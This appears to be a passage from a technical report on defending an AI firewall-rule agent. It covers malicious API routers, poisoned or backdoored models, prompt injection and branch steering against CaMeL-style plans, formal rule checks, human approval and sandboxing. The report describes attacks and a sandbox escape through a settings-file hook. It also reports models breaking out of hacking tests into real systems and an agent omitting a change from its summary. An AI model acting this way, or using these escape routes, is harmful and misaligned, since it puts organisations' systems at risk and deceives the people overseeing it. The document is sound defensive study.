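Another of their methods needs no access to the weights. A small classifier checks each command before it runs, and if the classifier flags it, a second model reads the conversation. Together they caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, which would be about 35 of the company's 2,000 rules a year. But every malicious command was the same upload of credentials, which looks dangerous in any conversation and much more suspicious than a rule labelled "backup vendor".

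### Replies altered in transit

Instead of installing a model, the company may rent one through a relay, also called a router, which passes requests to several providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the attractions of routers, including lower costs, simpler handling of access keys and a fallback when one model is unavailable.

Encryption doesn't protect the company from the relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the relay decrypts each request and opens a separate encrypted connection to the provider, so it can read the whole exchange. The agent can't verify that a reply is the one the provider sent. A relay could therefore add the "backup vendor" rule to a sound model's reply.

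Some relays already make such changes. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. Nine, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency.

Two of the routers tried to avoid detection. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, one behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents that were working on Rust or Go projects and acting without human approval. A test of 40 requests would have found nothing wrong with the first router. An attacker who controls a router can therefore make malicious behavior depend on a trigger without training a model.

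*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 replies. This is consistent with the earlier study, because if one paid relay in 28 is malicious, a sample of 20 has about a 48% chance of containing none. The tests also used single, harmless requests, which would not trigger a relay that attacks only autonomous agents.

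They did find other problems. Nine of the 20 relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, so a customer may not be getting the model it tested. Four returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, though none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did for identical requests. Those relays may have added instructions or may just count tokens differently, and the customer can't tell which.

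The simplest protection is to connect directly to the provider. A company that needs a relay could ask for signed replies, which would reveal any change made after signing. However, Liu and colleagues reported in April that no provider enforced such protection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the relay in a hardware-protected enclosure that can prove which software it is running. Both measures protect the reply only in transit, so they can't detect a backdoor in the model that wrote it.

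### Hardware faults

Hardware faults can also change a model by accident, by flipping bits in the memory that holds its weights. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied 6,814 agent runs, including more than 4,300 with a deliberate fault. For each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, because common error correction can repair only one flipped bit, and left the weight damaged throughout the run.

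Many of the resulting errors were obvious, such as a single token repeated until the output limit. In other runs, the agent still wrote fluently but took a wrong action, for example by misreading a number. A similar mistake in a firewall rule could let in the wrong machine.

On average, the faults hardly changed how often prompt injection succeeded. The researchers then chose one fault that had caused an injection to succeed and ran all the security tests on the model with that fault. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks that used the messaging service Slack. The model still did its ordinary work as well as before, so a company that measured only the quality of that work would not have noticed the damage.

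The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows how much damage one fault can do, but not how often such faults occur. Even if they are rare, reloading the weights from a verified file is easy and removes an error that exists only in memory.

### A model that departs from its owner's aims

A model may work against its owner even if nobody has tampered with it and no hardware has failed. Rubey and colleagues also tested undamaged models in simulated scenarios where an agent makes consequential decisions on its own. The models took a harmful action in 5.6% to 33.3% of runs, depending on the model. The scenarios were designed to study such behaviour, so these rates don't show how often models act harmfully in ordinary work.

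A model can also pursue its assigned goal by means its owner never authorised. Matsuoka describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models were solving hacking exercises with reduced safeguards. They broke out of the test network and into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The models had no hidden trigger, and no outsider was directing them. A firewall agent told to fix failing backups might likewise open the database to more machines than anyone intended.

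Matsuoka also reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found six in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. The test instructions said that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left it available, and the models at first treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. None of these incidents involved a firewall rule, but they show that instructions alone don't confine an agent to the systems it is allowed to access.

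### Laboratory results and real attacks

| Route | Laboratory evidence | Evidence from outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data and backdoored weights | Repeated successes, mostly on small and medium-sized models | No confirmed malicious case in a released model up to August 2026 |
| Malicious content elsewhere in a model's files | Researchers have demonstrated several hiding places | Real attacks |
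| Replies altered in transit | Researchers have built relays that do this | Nine malicious routers among 428 |
| Hardware faults | One fault greatly increased susceptibility to injection | None from the agent study, which created all its own faults |
| Departure from the owner's aims | Harmful actions in simulated scenarios | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations during hacking tests |

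Matsuoka reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released model. This is only weak reassurance, because a well-made backdoor shows no sign of being there. It is possible to plant one during full-scale training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model with a deliberately planted, harmless trigger of nine Latin tokens that makes it switch from English to French.

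Attackers have so far found easier ways to use model files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of the model files. The attacker later changed the chat template, the text that wraps every prompt, so that the model printed a command for unpacking the program. The download count doesn't show how many people ran that command.

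For a company choosing a model today, a dishonest relay or a doctored file is therefore a better documented danger than a trained backdoor. Current evidence suggests that a backdoor is less likely, but it is harder to find.

### What a buyer can check

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Who trained the model, and who changed it later | Whether the record is true, or the training data clean |
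| Signed weights | That the file is the one the signer released | Whether the signer's model has a backdoor |
| Pinned version | That the company is running the file it tested | Whether that file contains a trigger the tests missed |
| Review by another provider's model | That two models disagree about a rule | Whether a rule that both accept is safe |

**Provenance** checks should cover every step between the original developer and the company. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that third parties quickly repackage released models in compressed form, and that many users run these versions. Whoever compresses a model has the same opportunity to add a backdoor as its original publisher. A company can avoid this risk by compressing the original weights itself.

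A signature, or a hash from the publisher, should cover the chat template and other settings as well as the weights. Neither can reveal malicious content that was already in the file when the publisher signed or hashed it. The signatures on Red Hat's compromised packages, for example, were authentic. Chu similarly notes that the text of a shared plugin can mislead an agent even when the file's hash is correct.

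**Pinning** means staying with one exact version of a model until the company has tested the next. It would have protected someone who downloaded one of the booby-trapped models before the attacker changed its template, although the file would still have contained the hidden program. The drawback is that newer models tend to resist prompt injection better.

A rented model is harder to pin, because the customer sees only a version name, and a relay can put any name in its reply. The company can regularly send the same test questions to the relay and to the provider, as Wu and colleagues did, and investigate if the answers diverge. This can reveal a substituted model, but not a relay that changes one reply in a thousand.

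A reviewing model from a different provider is unlikely to share a backdoor added to one particular model. It may share one that came from the public web, since both developers could have trained on the same poisoned pages. The company should also reach the two providers through separate connections, because a relay that handles both could insert a rule and then forge the reviewer's approval. Withholding the ticket from the reviewer protects it from both hostile text and any backdoor trigger in the ticket.

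## Restricting and checking the rules the model may write

A model that has read a hostile ticket or carries a backdoor can harm the firewall only through the rules it proposes. The company can therefore limit what those rules may contain and have a program check each one before it goes live.

### A form instead of commands

The simplest restriction is to stop the model from writing firewall commands. Instead, it fills in a typed form, in which each field accepts only one kind of value. An ordinary program, the compiler, then turns the form into commands, and the same form always produces the same commands. For the company in the example, the form might look like this:

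| Field | What the compiler accepts |
|---|---|
| Action | Allow or drop |
| Source | "Anywhere", or a name from the company's list of machines, networks and approved vendors |
| Destination | A name from the list of internal machines |
| Port | A port that the list gives for that destination |
| Expiry | A date no more than 30 days away |

These lists are allowlists, since the compiler rejects anything that isn't on them. The model can't write the "backup vendor" rule because 203.0.113.7 has no name on the list of sources. It can only pick a vendor that finance staff have approved, and the compiler supplies the address. If a bad rule gets through, it expires within 30 days unless someone renews it.

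*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* describes a prototype of this design for Palo Alto Networks firewalls. One model matches the names in an administrator's request to entries in a file that describes the network. A second model fills in the form, which the paper calls an intermediate representation, and a compiler writes the commands.

The prototype has four checks, but only the Safety Gate can block a rule. It rejects rules that allow traffic from anywhere to anywhere or that are missing fields such as the protocol. The other three only produce warnings. One of them uses Batfish, a network analysis tool, to find syntax errors and references to objects that don't exist. Batfish could also work out which machines can reach the database, but the prototype does not yet use it for this.

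The malicious rule would pass the Safety Gate, and the faulty rule could too. The faulty rule drops all traffic to port 443, but the gate checks only for rules that allow too much.

The prototype passed about 85% of its tests. Each test paired a request with the form and the commands it should produce, and the prototype had to match both exactly. Most failures came from ambiguous requests or unusual command syntax. This pass rate measures how accurately the prototype translates requests, not whether anyone should have made them. One sample request was to let the web server reach the database on port 5432. If an attacker changed the request to name his own machine instead of the web server, an accurate translation would give his machine access to the database.

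Detection rules are harder to fit into a form because they describe behaviour. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) restricts them with templates instead. Its system reads a report about an attack, finds the most similar rule in a collection of vetted rules, and has a model adapt it. A second model criticises each draft until the rule is valid and matches the report.

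The researchers assume that the report is authentic. If an attacker wrote it, a rule that matches the report may be the one the attacker wanted, and the second model would help the attacker get it. Limiting the system to existing rules would also greatly reduce coverage, because an earlier study they cite found rules for only 60 of 193 attack patterns.

### An agent that may only block

The company could go further and allow the agent only to tighten access. A program would compare the traffic the firewall allows before and after a change, and reject the change if anything new could get through. The agent could add a rule that drops traffic, but couldn't add one that allows it or delete an existing block. The program would reject the "backup vendor" rule, whatever its address or label.

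This is safer because the agent can no longer open a path to the database. The worst it can do is interrupt a service, which people usually notice. But an attacker may want an interruption. He could send a ticket claiming that attacks are coming from 10.0.9.0/24, the subnet from which administrators manage the firewall. If the agent blocked that subnet, the administrators would lose the access they need to remove the block.

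Blocking a server that supplies security updates is less noticeable, and it leaves known flaws unpatched. The attacker may be able to cause this without writing any instructions, because packets can carry a forged source address. He can fill the firewall's log with hostile traffic that appears to come from the update server.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a policy that forbids a security agent from blocking any address that comes from an untrusted source. This would be too strict for the firewall agent if it treated the logs as untrusted, because a real attacker's address often appears nowhere else. The company could trust the address field in the firewall's own log and distrust addresses in free text, but a packet with a forged source address would get past that distinction.

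A short list of addresses that the agent may never block deals with the most dangerous cases. It should include the administrators' subnet, the update servers and the machine that collects the logs. Blocks on other addresses could expire after an hour. An attacker could provoke them again, but having to do so repeatedly would make him easier to notice.

### Permitted items that can do too much

An allowlist can also fail when an item on it permits more than the person who added it intended. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email. An injected prompt can get such a system to send out confidential data in a plausible message. Similarly, a list of approved package sources that included npm would have permitted the packages that spread the Mini Shai-Hulud worm.

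The form above has the same weakness. Each field has its own list, so the model could let an approved catering firm reach the database, because both are listed. The company should list permitted combinations instead, such as one vendor, one backup server and one port. Even then, if the vendor uses a cloud service that shares one address among many customers, the rule admits all those customers.

Narrow lists need more maintenance. If each new vendor requires a new combination, an engineer has to write much of what the model was supposed to write. The extra work is still worthwhile for the database, but a broad list may be good enough for a test network that holds no real data.

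### Fixing the plan before the model reads the ticket

Within the lists, the model still has choices, and hostile text can influence them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose six designs that limit this influence. Their common principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. Applied to the firewall agent, the designs work as follows:

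| Design | How it restricts the agent | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results | Its choice from the menu, if the text is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any ticket or log | The values those actions use, such as an address |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and returns only a yes or no | The answer about that ticket |
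| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads tickets; another reads them but has no tools | The values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before anything reads the ticket | The values in the program, and which of its branches runs |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the request once the model has turned it into a query | The query |

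CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs and records where each value came from. For the backup ticket, it could work like this:

1. An administrator writes a standing instruction: for each access ticket, find the vendor it names and, if the vendor is approved, propose a rule.
2. A planning model turns the instruction into a short program without seeing any ticket.
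3. An interpreter runs the program and gives the ticket to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model extracts the vendor's name.
4. The interpreter stores the name with a label recording that it came from the ticket. Anything computed from the name inherits the label.
5. Before the program proposes a rule, a policy checks the labels. The company's policy might require the source address to come from the locked vendor list.

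Text in the ticket can change the name that the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program. If the planning model had written a program that took the address from the ticket, the label would show that the address came from there, and the policy would reject the rule.

If the company passes the ticket to the planning model as the request, the hostile text reaches the model directly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that fixing the plan in advance gives no protection against an injection in the request itself.

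### How false data gets around a fixed plan

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding commands, but false information can still affect which of the plan's branches the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this attack, called branch steering, on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for whatever might appear. In the demonstration, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, and following it took the agent to a site that the attacker controlled.

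Plans with more branches give an attacker more options. The computer-use plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for a simpler benchmark. If the firewall agent's plan has one branch that blocks an attacker and another that opens a port when backups fail, a false error message could make the agent open the port. Each branch must therefore be safe even if it runs at the wrong time.

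Some plans effectively still let the attacker choose which tool to use. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without its policy checks on a task that told it to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so whoever wrote the file could pick the tool. The attack succeeded in two trials.

The LLMbda system labels every value in a small programming language. Computer-checked proofs show that untrusted data can't influence protected results except through a step called endorsement, in which a program declares the data trustworthy. If a plan contains no endorsement, even a fully compromised model can't get past the checks in the trusted tools, which matters for a company that can't rule out a backdoor. The guarantee holds only if programmers label the data sources correctly and put a check in every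 sensitive tool.

An agent built on LLMbda resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on a set of banking tasks. Both successful attacks relied on endorsement. The paper describes a user telling the agent to act on a file whose contents the attacker had replaced with a payment request. An access ticket is similar, because the agent's job is to act on it. Labels can show that the request came from outside, but someone still has to decide whether an outsider may make it.

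Labels can also go missing. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program actually changes the variable. For example, a program might set a variable to "yes" and change it to "no" if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its "public" label even though its value reveals that the balance is not low. A policy that relies on the label would allow that value to be disclosed.

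Protections can also fail when agents pass work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read a database containing a hostile instruction, and a coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to a third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and also emailed the data to the attacker.

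The same could happen if one agent summarised the company's logs and another wrote firewall rules from the summary. The researchers solve this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the separate channels, averaged over five models with 949 attacked runs each.

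The benefit was much smaller for the strongest models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, and attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 1.5% of runs. But the test used fixed attacks from a known benchmark, and the separate channels don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

### What a fixed plan costs

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks | Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest |
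| CaMeL on banking tasks | Turning on the policy checks halved the share of tasks completed |
| CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 tasks with no attack | Both blocked the plan in 17 tasks |
| CaMeL adapted to computer use | The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models |

Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches it wrote in advance. In some runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby ones, and the agent that had asked for it carried on without noticing. A firewall agent might likewise use the record of a machine with a similar name, so the program should compare the name in each answer with the name it asked for.

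These drawbacks come from varied tasks, each of which needs its own plan. A company that handles the same kind of access ticket every day could have an engineer write one plan and reuse it. The company would then need no planning model, and its engineers could improve the plan whenever a ticket failed. Investigating an unfamiliar fault is a better reason to accept a less restricted agent, provided the agent has no permission to change anything.

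### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each action as it happens, so it may find a problem only after the agent has done most of the work. Its policies also apply to only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues added a program that checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. The program converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and searches every path through the diagram, a method called model checking.

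A company could state one requirement for its firewall agent like this:

AG(install_rule ⇒ approval_granted)

A means "on every path" and G means "at every point", so a plan fails the check if any path installs a rule without approval. The checker then returns that path as a counterexample, and the planning model tries to repair the plan.

The researchers tested seven requirements for a security agent, such as confirming which machine is affected before isolating it. They wrote one unsafe plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the plan that blocked an untrusted address. Because the researchers had chosen requirements that CaMeL's policies can't easily express, the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails in practice.

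Their approval requirement is also weak, because a plan has to request approval before isolating a machine but doesn't have to receive it. The plan they class as safe requests approval, then isolates the machine on a later line without checking the answer. That is safe only if the approval tool halts the plan when someone refuses. If it doesn't, an attacker who knew this wouldn't have to deceive the reviewer.

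CaMeLoT can have a model draft the requirements from the user's request, but the model only fills in one of ten fixed forms, such as "B is allowed only after A". Trusted code rejects requirements that name unknown tools and writes the formula. This prevents badly formed requirements, but the model can still omit necessary ones.

### PACE and the two bad rules

*PACE*, by Samdaliri and Yao, applies formal checks to firewall rules proposed by a model. A program in the operating system's kernel reports suspicious traffic, the model proposes a rule in a fixed format, and a verifier checks it. Only a rule that passes every check goes to the firewall.

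The first check, called Φ, tests whether a rule is plausible given what the company knows about its own network:

d(O, K) ≤ δ

O is the proposed rule, and K is the company's knowledge, such as which services are essential and which addresses are internal. d measures how far the rule departs from a safe configuration, and the company chooses the limit δ. In the prototype, d counts violations in five categories: blocking essential ports, blocking essential services, blocking management addresses, using wildcards, and conflicting with existing blocks on malicious networks.

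The verifier then checks five invariants, I1 to I5. PACE's rule format names a target but no source, so the company would have to add a source field before it could run its two bad rules through the checks. The results would be:

| Check | Requirement | Faulty block on port 443 | Malicious "backup vendor" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ | The rule has no more than δ violations | Fails, unless δ is high | Passes with no violations |
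| I1 | No rule blocks an essential service | Fails | Passes |
| I2 | No two rules contradict each other | Depends on the rule's priority | Passes |
| I3 | Every connection gets exactly one verdict | Depends on the rule's priority | Passes |
| I4 | Chains of dependent rules come to an end | Passes | Passes |
| I5 | An earlier verified state exists to restore | Passes | Passes |

I1 stops the faulty rule if the company has listed its website as an essential service. The malicious rule passes because it blocks nothing, uses no wildcard and contradicts nothing, since it has a higher priority than the firewall's default block. It would fail only if 203.0.113.7 were already on a list of malicious networks.

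The checks mostly protect services from interruption, which makes sense for a system that responds to attacks by blocking traffic. To stop the malicious rule, the company has to describe the harm, either by adding a category to Φ or by adding an invariant. For example, I6 could require that for every source s other than 10.0.1.10,

f(P, ⟨s, 10.0.2.20, 5432, TCP⟩) = 0

where P is the full set of rules and f is 1 if the firewall allows the connection and 0 if it doesn't. In words, only the web server may reach the database. The malicious rule breaks I6.

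The researchers had ChatGPT-5 write 1,000 rules, and 963 passed every check. They attribute the rejections mainly to I4, but in their results 23 rules failed Φ and only 14 others failed I4. No rule that passed Φ broke any of the other four invariants.

The researchers didn't plant any harmful rules, so the 96.3% pass rate shows only how often a cooperative model follows its instructions, not how many harmful rules the verifier would catch. They list attackers who manipulate the model's input among the threats, but they also count the model as a trusted part of the system. The verifier can enforce I1 and I6 even if the model is untrustworthy, but the model's good behaviour is the only protection against harms that no invariant covers. The prototype also had no enforcement layer, so its rules never reached a real firewall.

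When a rule fails a check, PACE gives the model the invariant that the rule broke and instructions for correcting the rule. This feedback helps the model fix genuine mistakes, but it also shows an attacker who controls the model's output what to avoid. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts. If an outsider wrote any part of the ticket, the company should also send it to an engineer after a rejection.

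### Two harmless rules that open a path

Checking every rule against the whole configuration takes time, and PACE has a theorem meant to avoid this. According to the theorem, if two sets of rules each pass the verifier, the combined set is also safe, provided that the invariants are "closed under conjunction" and conflicts between rules are transitive. New rules could then go live without a check of the full set.

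Suppose the company installs a reporting server at 10.0.3.15, which needs data from the database. The company can no longer require that only the web server reach the database. It replaces I6 with a requirement about paths: no chain of permitted connections may lead from the internet to the database, except through the web server. The agent then proposes two rules for two tickets:

| Rule | From | To | Port | Action |
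|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: contractor maintains the reporting server | 203.0.113.7 | 10.0.3.15 | 22 | Allow |
| B: reporting server reads the database | 10.0.3.15 | 10.0.2.20 | 5432 | Allow |

Rule A lets the outside machine log in to the reporting server, and rule B lets the reporting server reach the database. Without rule B, the reporting server can't reach the database, and without rule A, no outsider can reach the reporting server. Each rule passes when the verifier adds it on its own to the original configuration, but together they let 203.0.113.7 reach the database in two steps.

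The theorem doesn't apply to the path requirement because the closure assumption fails. For the theorem to work, closure has to mean that if two sets of rules each satisfy an invariant, the combined set does too. Two sets that each satisfy the path requirement can violate it when combined. The assumption about conflicts does hold, because two rules that allow different connections don't contradict each other.

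Even PACE's own I2 lacks this property. Two sets of rules can each be consistent but conflict when combined, for example if one allows a connection and the other drops it at the same priority. The theorem therefore assumes much of what the company needs to find out.

The solution is to check the complete configuration that each change would produce. For the path requirement, a program marks every machine that the firewall lets the internet reach, then every machine that those machines can reach, and so on until it finds nothing new. It leaves out the web server, the permitted exception. If it marks the database, the program rejects the change. Once rule A is live, this check rejects rule B.

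This search makes the pessimistic assumption that anyone who can connect to a machine may be able to take it over, so it will reject some harmless changes. Skipping the full check would save little time, though. In PACE's tests on a laptop, checking time grew almost in proportion to the number of rules and was negligible compared with the tens of minutes that manual deployment can take. Those tests didn't include a path search, but it would also be quick for a network this small.

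### What a gate can guarantee

Bilal and colleagues give a general form for a check between a proposal and its execution. A gate is a function

g(a, E, Π, I) → allow or deny

where a is the proposed action, E is the record of the tools the agent used and what they returned, Π is the company's policy and I is the set of invariants. For the malicious rule, E would include the ticket and the result of looking up the vendor. Π might require a contract with any outside firm, and I would include the requirement about the database.

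The agent must not be able to bypass the gate, so only the gate's program holds credentials that can change the firewall, and the agent can't edit the program, the policy or the invariants.

A gate is sound if it never allows an action that breaks a requirement it models. Bilal and colleagues point out that soundness guarantees nothing beyond those requirements, and list four ways in which an allowed action can still do harm:

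- **Unmodelled state.** A forgotten remote-access connection may bypass the firewall, so the gate calculates paths on an incomplete map.
- **Stale evidence.** The vendor list may still contain a firm whose contract ended last month.
- **Defects in the checker.** A programmer may have written the database's address incorrectly in the invariant.
- **Failure during execution.** The firewall may install only half of a change, or put a rule in the wrong place.

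An attacker can exploit the first two by looking for whatever the company forgot to record. The gate can also make a wrong decision if its input is false. If it accepts a contract number because the number appears in the ticket, whoever wrote the ticket has supplied the evidence for their own request. Bilal and colleagues recommend ranking sources by authority, and they class tickets as useful for advice, below verified records but above text supplied from outside. A customer's ticket is also text supplied from outside, so the company should give it the lower rank and have the gate look up the contract in the company's own records.

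The gate function is a proposed template that the review doesn't test in a working system. It is mainly useful to the company as a list of what to specify. An engineer can't know what the gate will stop without knowing which records belong in E and which invariants belong in I.

### Human approval

Some decisions can't be reduced to an invariant. A program can show that a rule would let a new firm reach the database, but a person may have to decide whether the firm should have that access. Bilal and colleagues propose giving the reviewer a fixed set of items instead of a conversation with the agent: the exact change, its preconditions, the results of the checks, a plan for trying it on a small part of the system, the conditions for undoing it, and links to the evidence.

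The reviewer of the "backup vendor" rule would benefit most from seeing its effect, calculated by a program. The screen should show that one machine can reach the database now, that two could reach it after the change, and that the second is outside the company. It should also show that the address came from a customer's ticket and that no approved vendor uses it. Labels like those CaMeL keeps can record where the address came from, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data this way could make human review more effective.

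The approval screen should show the model's explanation last and clearly label it as the model's. PACE's format has a justification field that the model fills in, so a false rule can come with a convincing reason. Samdaliri and Yao suggest generating explanations from the verifier's results instead. These would be harder to fake because they would describe what the verifier checked. The approval should apply only to the exact rule on the screen. If the system records a hash of that rule and checks it against the rule about to be installed, nobody can substitute another rule after approval.

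There is good evidence that agents can produce misleading explanations. In the telemetry experiments, an agent added correct technical details to an attacker's false diagnosis, and in NVIDIA's demonstration, Codex left the change it had made out of its summary. But neither measured how often engineers believed what the agents wrote.

There is less evidence on approval fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, but they give no measurements. The concern is reasonable. How much and how soon reviewers lose attention probably depends on the number of requests and how easy they are to understand.

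The company can reduce the number of rules engineers must review by letting the agent add temporary blocks without approval. Reviewing all 2,000 of the agent's rules at three minutes each would take 100 hours a year. If only a tenth of them open new access and the rest are temporary blocks, an engineer could spend ten minutes on each of the 200 that need review and finish in about 33 hours. Blocks would also take effect immediately, whereas waiting for approval could let an attack continue.

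An organization can test how often its reviewers miss harmful rules by occasionally adding one to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents its installation. The test rules should come with convincing explanations, and some should arrive at the end of a busy day. If reviewers catch all 20 test rules in a year, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 15% (the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three).

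## Sandboxing the model and trying out its rules

A program that checks proposed rules protects the firewall only if the agent has no other way to change the firewall. A sandbox can block the agent from making changes that bypass the check. The company can also test a rule in a copy of the network or against recorded traffic before it affects any customer.

### Limits on the agent

The firewall agent needs to read tickets and logs, connect to its model's provider, and write proposed rules to one folder. The sandbox should block its access to all other files and network connections. Limits on memory, running time and the number of programs the agent can start keep a runaway command from using up the machine's resources.

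A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access, as Anthropic explains in its guide to the sandbox in Claude Code. Without network limits, a compromised agent could read a login key and send it to an attacker. If only the network is limited, the agent could alter system files to gain network access.

The firewall's password should stay outside the sandbox. If the agent needs another credential, Claude Code can give its commands a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real value in requests to approved hosts. A malicious command then can't steal the credential, but it can still use the credential on those hosts while it runs.

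These limits work even when the model does not detect an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect because the request came from the user, but a sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the outside server would have prevented the leak.

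### What the sandbox shares with the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network.

| Type | Shared with the host | Separate from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and all files that the policy doesn't put off limits | Only the permissions of the enclosed programs |
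| Container | The kernel, and any folders the owner mounts | Files, list of running programs, and usually the network set-up |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware, and any folders the owner mounts | The same as a container, plus its own kernel |

A program can escape from an operating-system sandbox or a container by exploiting a flaw in the kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes small virtual machines that each run their own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it would also need a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or a way out through a mounted folder.

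Stronger isolation has drawbacks. A virtual machine takes longer to start, and Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor the agent inside one. A company that isolates its agent this way should therefore send the agent's records out of the sandbox as the agent works. Those records need protection too, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent can't modify.

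### Default settings

Vendors set different sandboxing defaults for their agents. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a sandbox that Codex applies automatically, and Cursor's *Terminal* describes a similar default for the commands that Cursor's agent runs. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a product that runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine.

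| Product | Files the agent's commands can change | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's machine | The project folder and temporary folders | None |
| Claude Code, with the sandbox on | The project folder and a temporary folder | New hosts need approval, except in the mode that bypasses permissions |
| Docker's virtual machine | Everything inside the machine, and the mounted project folder | None, unless a rule allows the destination |

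Claude Code's sandbox defaults suit programmers, and a company should tighten them for an agent that writes security rules. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. The agent may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after a person or a reviewing model approves. Administrators can switch off both exceptions.

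The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in file tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside it. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes a similar boundary in Visual Studio Code, where built-in tools go through separate permission checks. The company can enclose everything by running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine.

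A sandbox can also make human approval more useful, because people can look harder at each request if they see fewer of them. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests piled up. The approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic's sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

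### A settings file that didn't exist yet

A sandbox can fail if its designers protect existing files but forget that an agent can create new ones. NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (2026) records such a flaw in Claude Code before version 2.1.2. The Linux sandbox let commands write to the project's settings folder. It protected settings.local.json there, but not settings.json if that file was missing when the session began.

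Malicious code in the sandbox could therefore create settings.json with a session-start hook. The next time the user started Claude Code, the hook would run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026), which reproduces the official GitHub advisory, adds that users with automatic updates received the fix.

Claude Code's Linux sandbox uses Bubblewrap, which protects a file by mounting a read-only view over it. This works only if something exists at that path, so it is easy to leave a missing settings file unprotected. Claude Code now puts an empty read-only placeholder there while a command runs and removes it afterwards.

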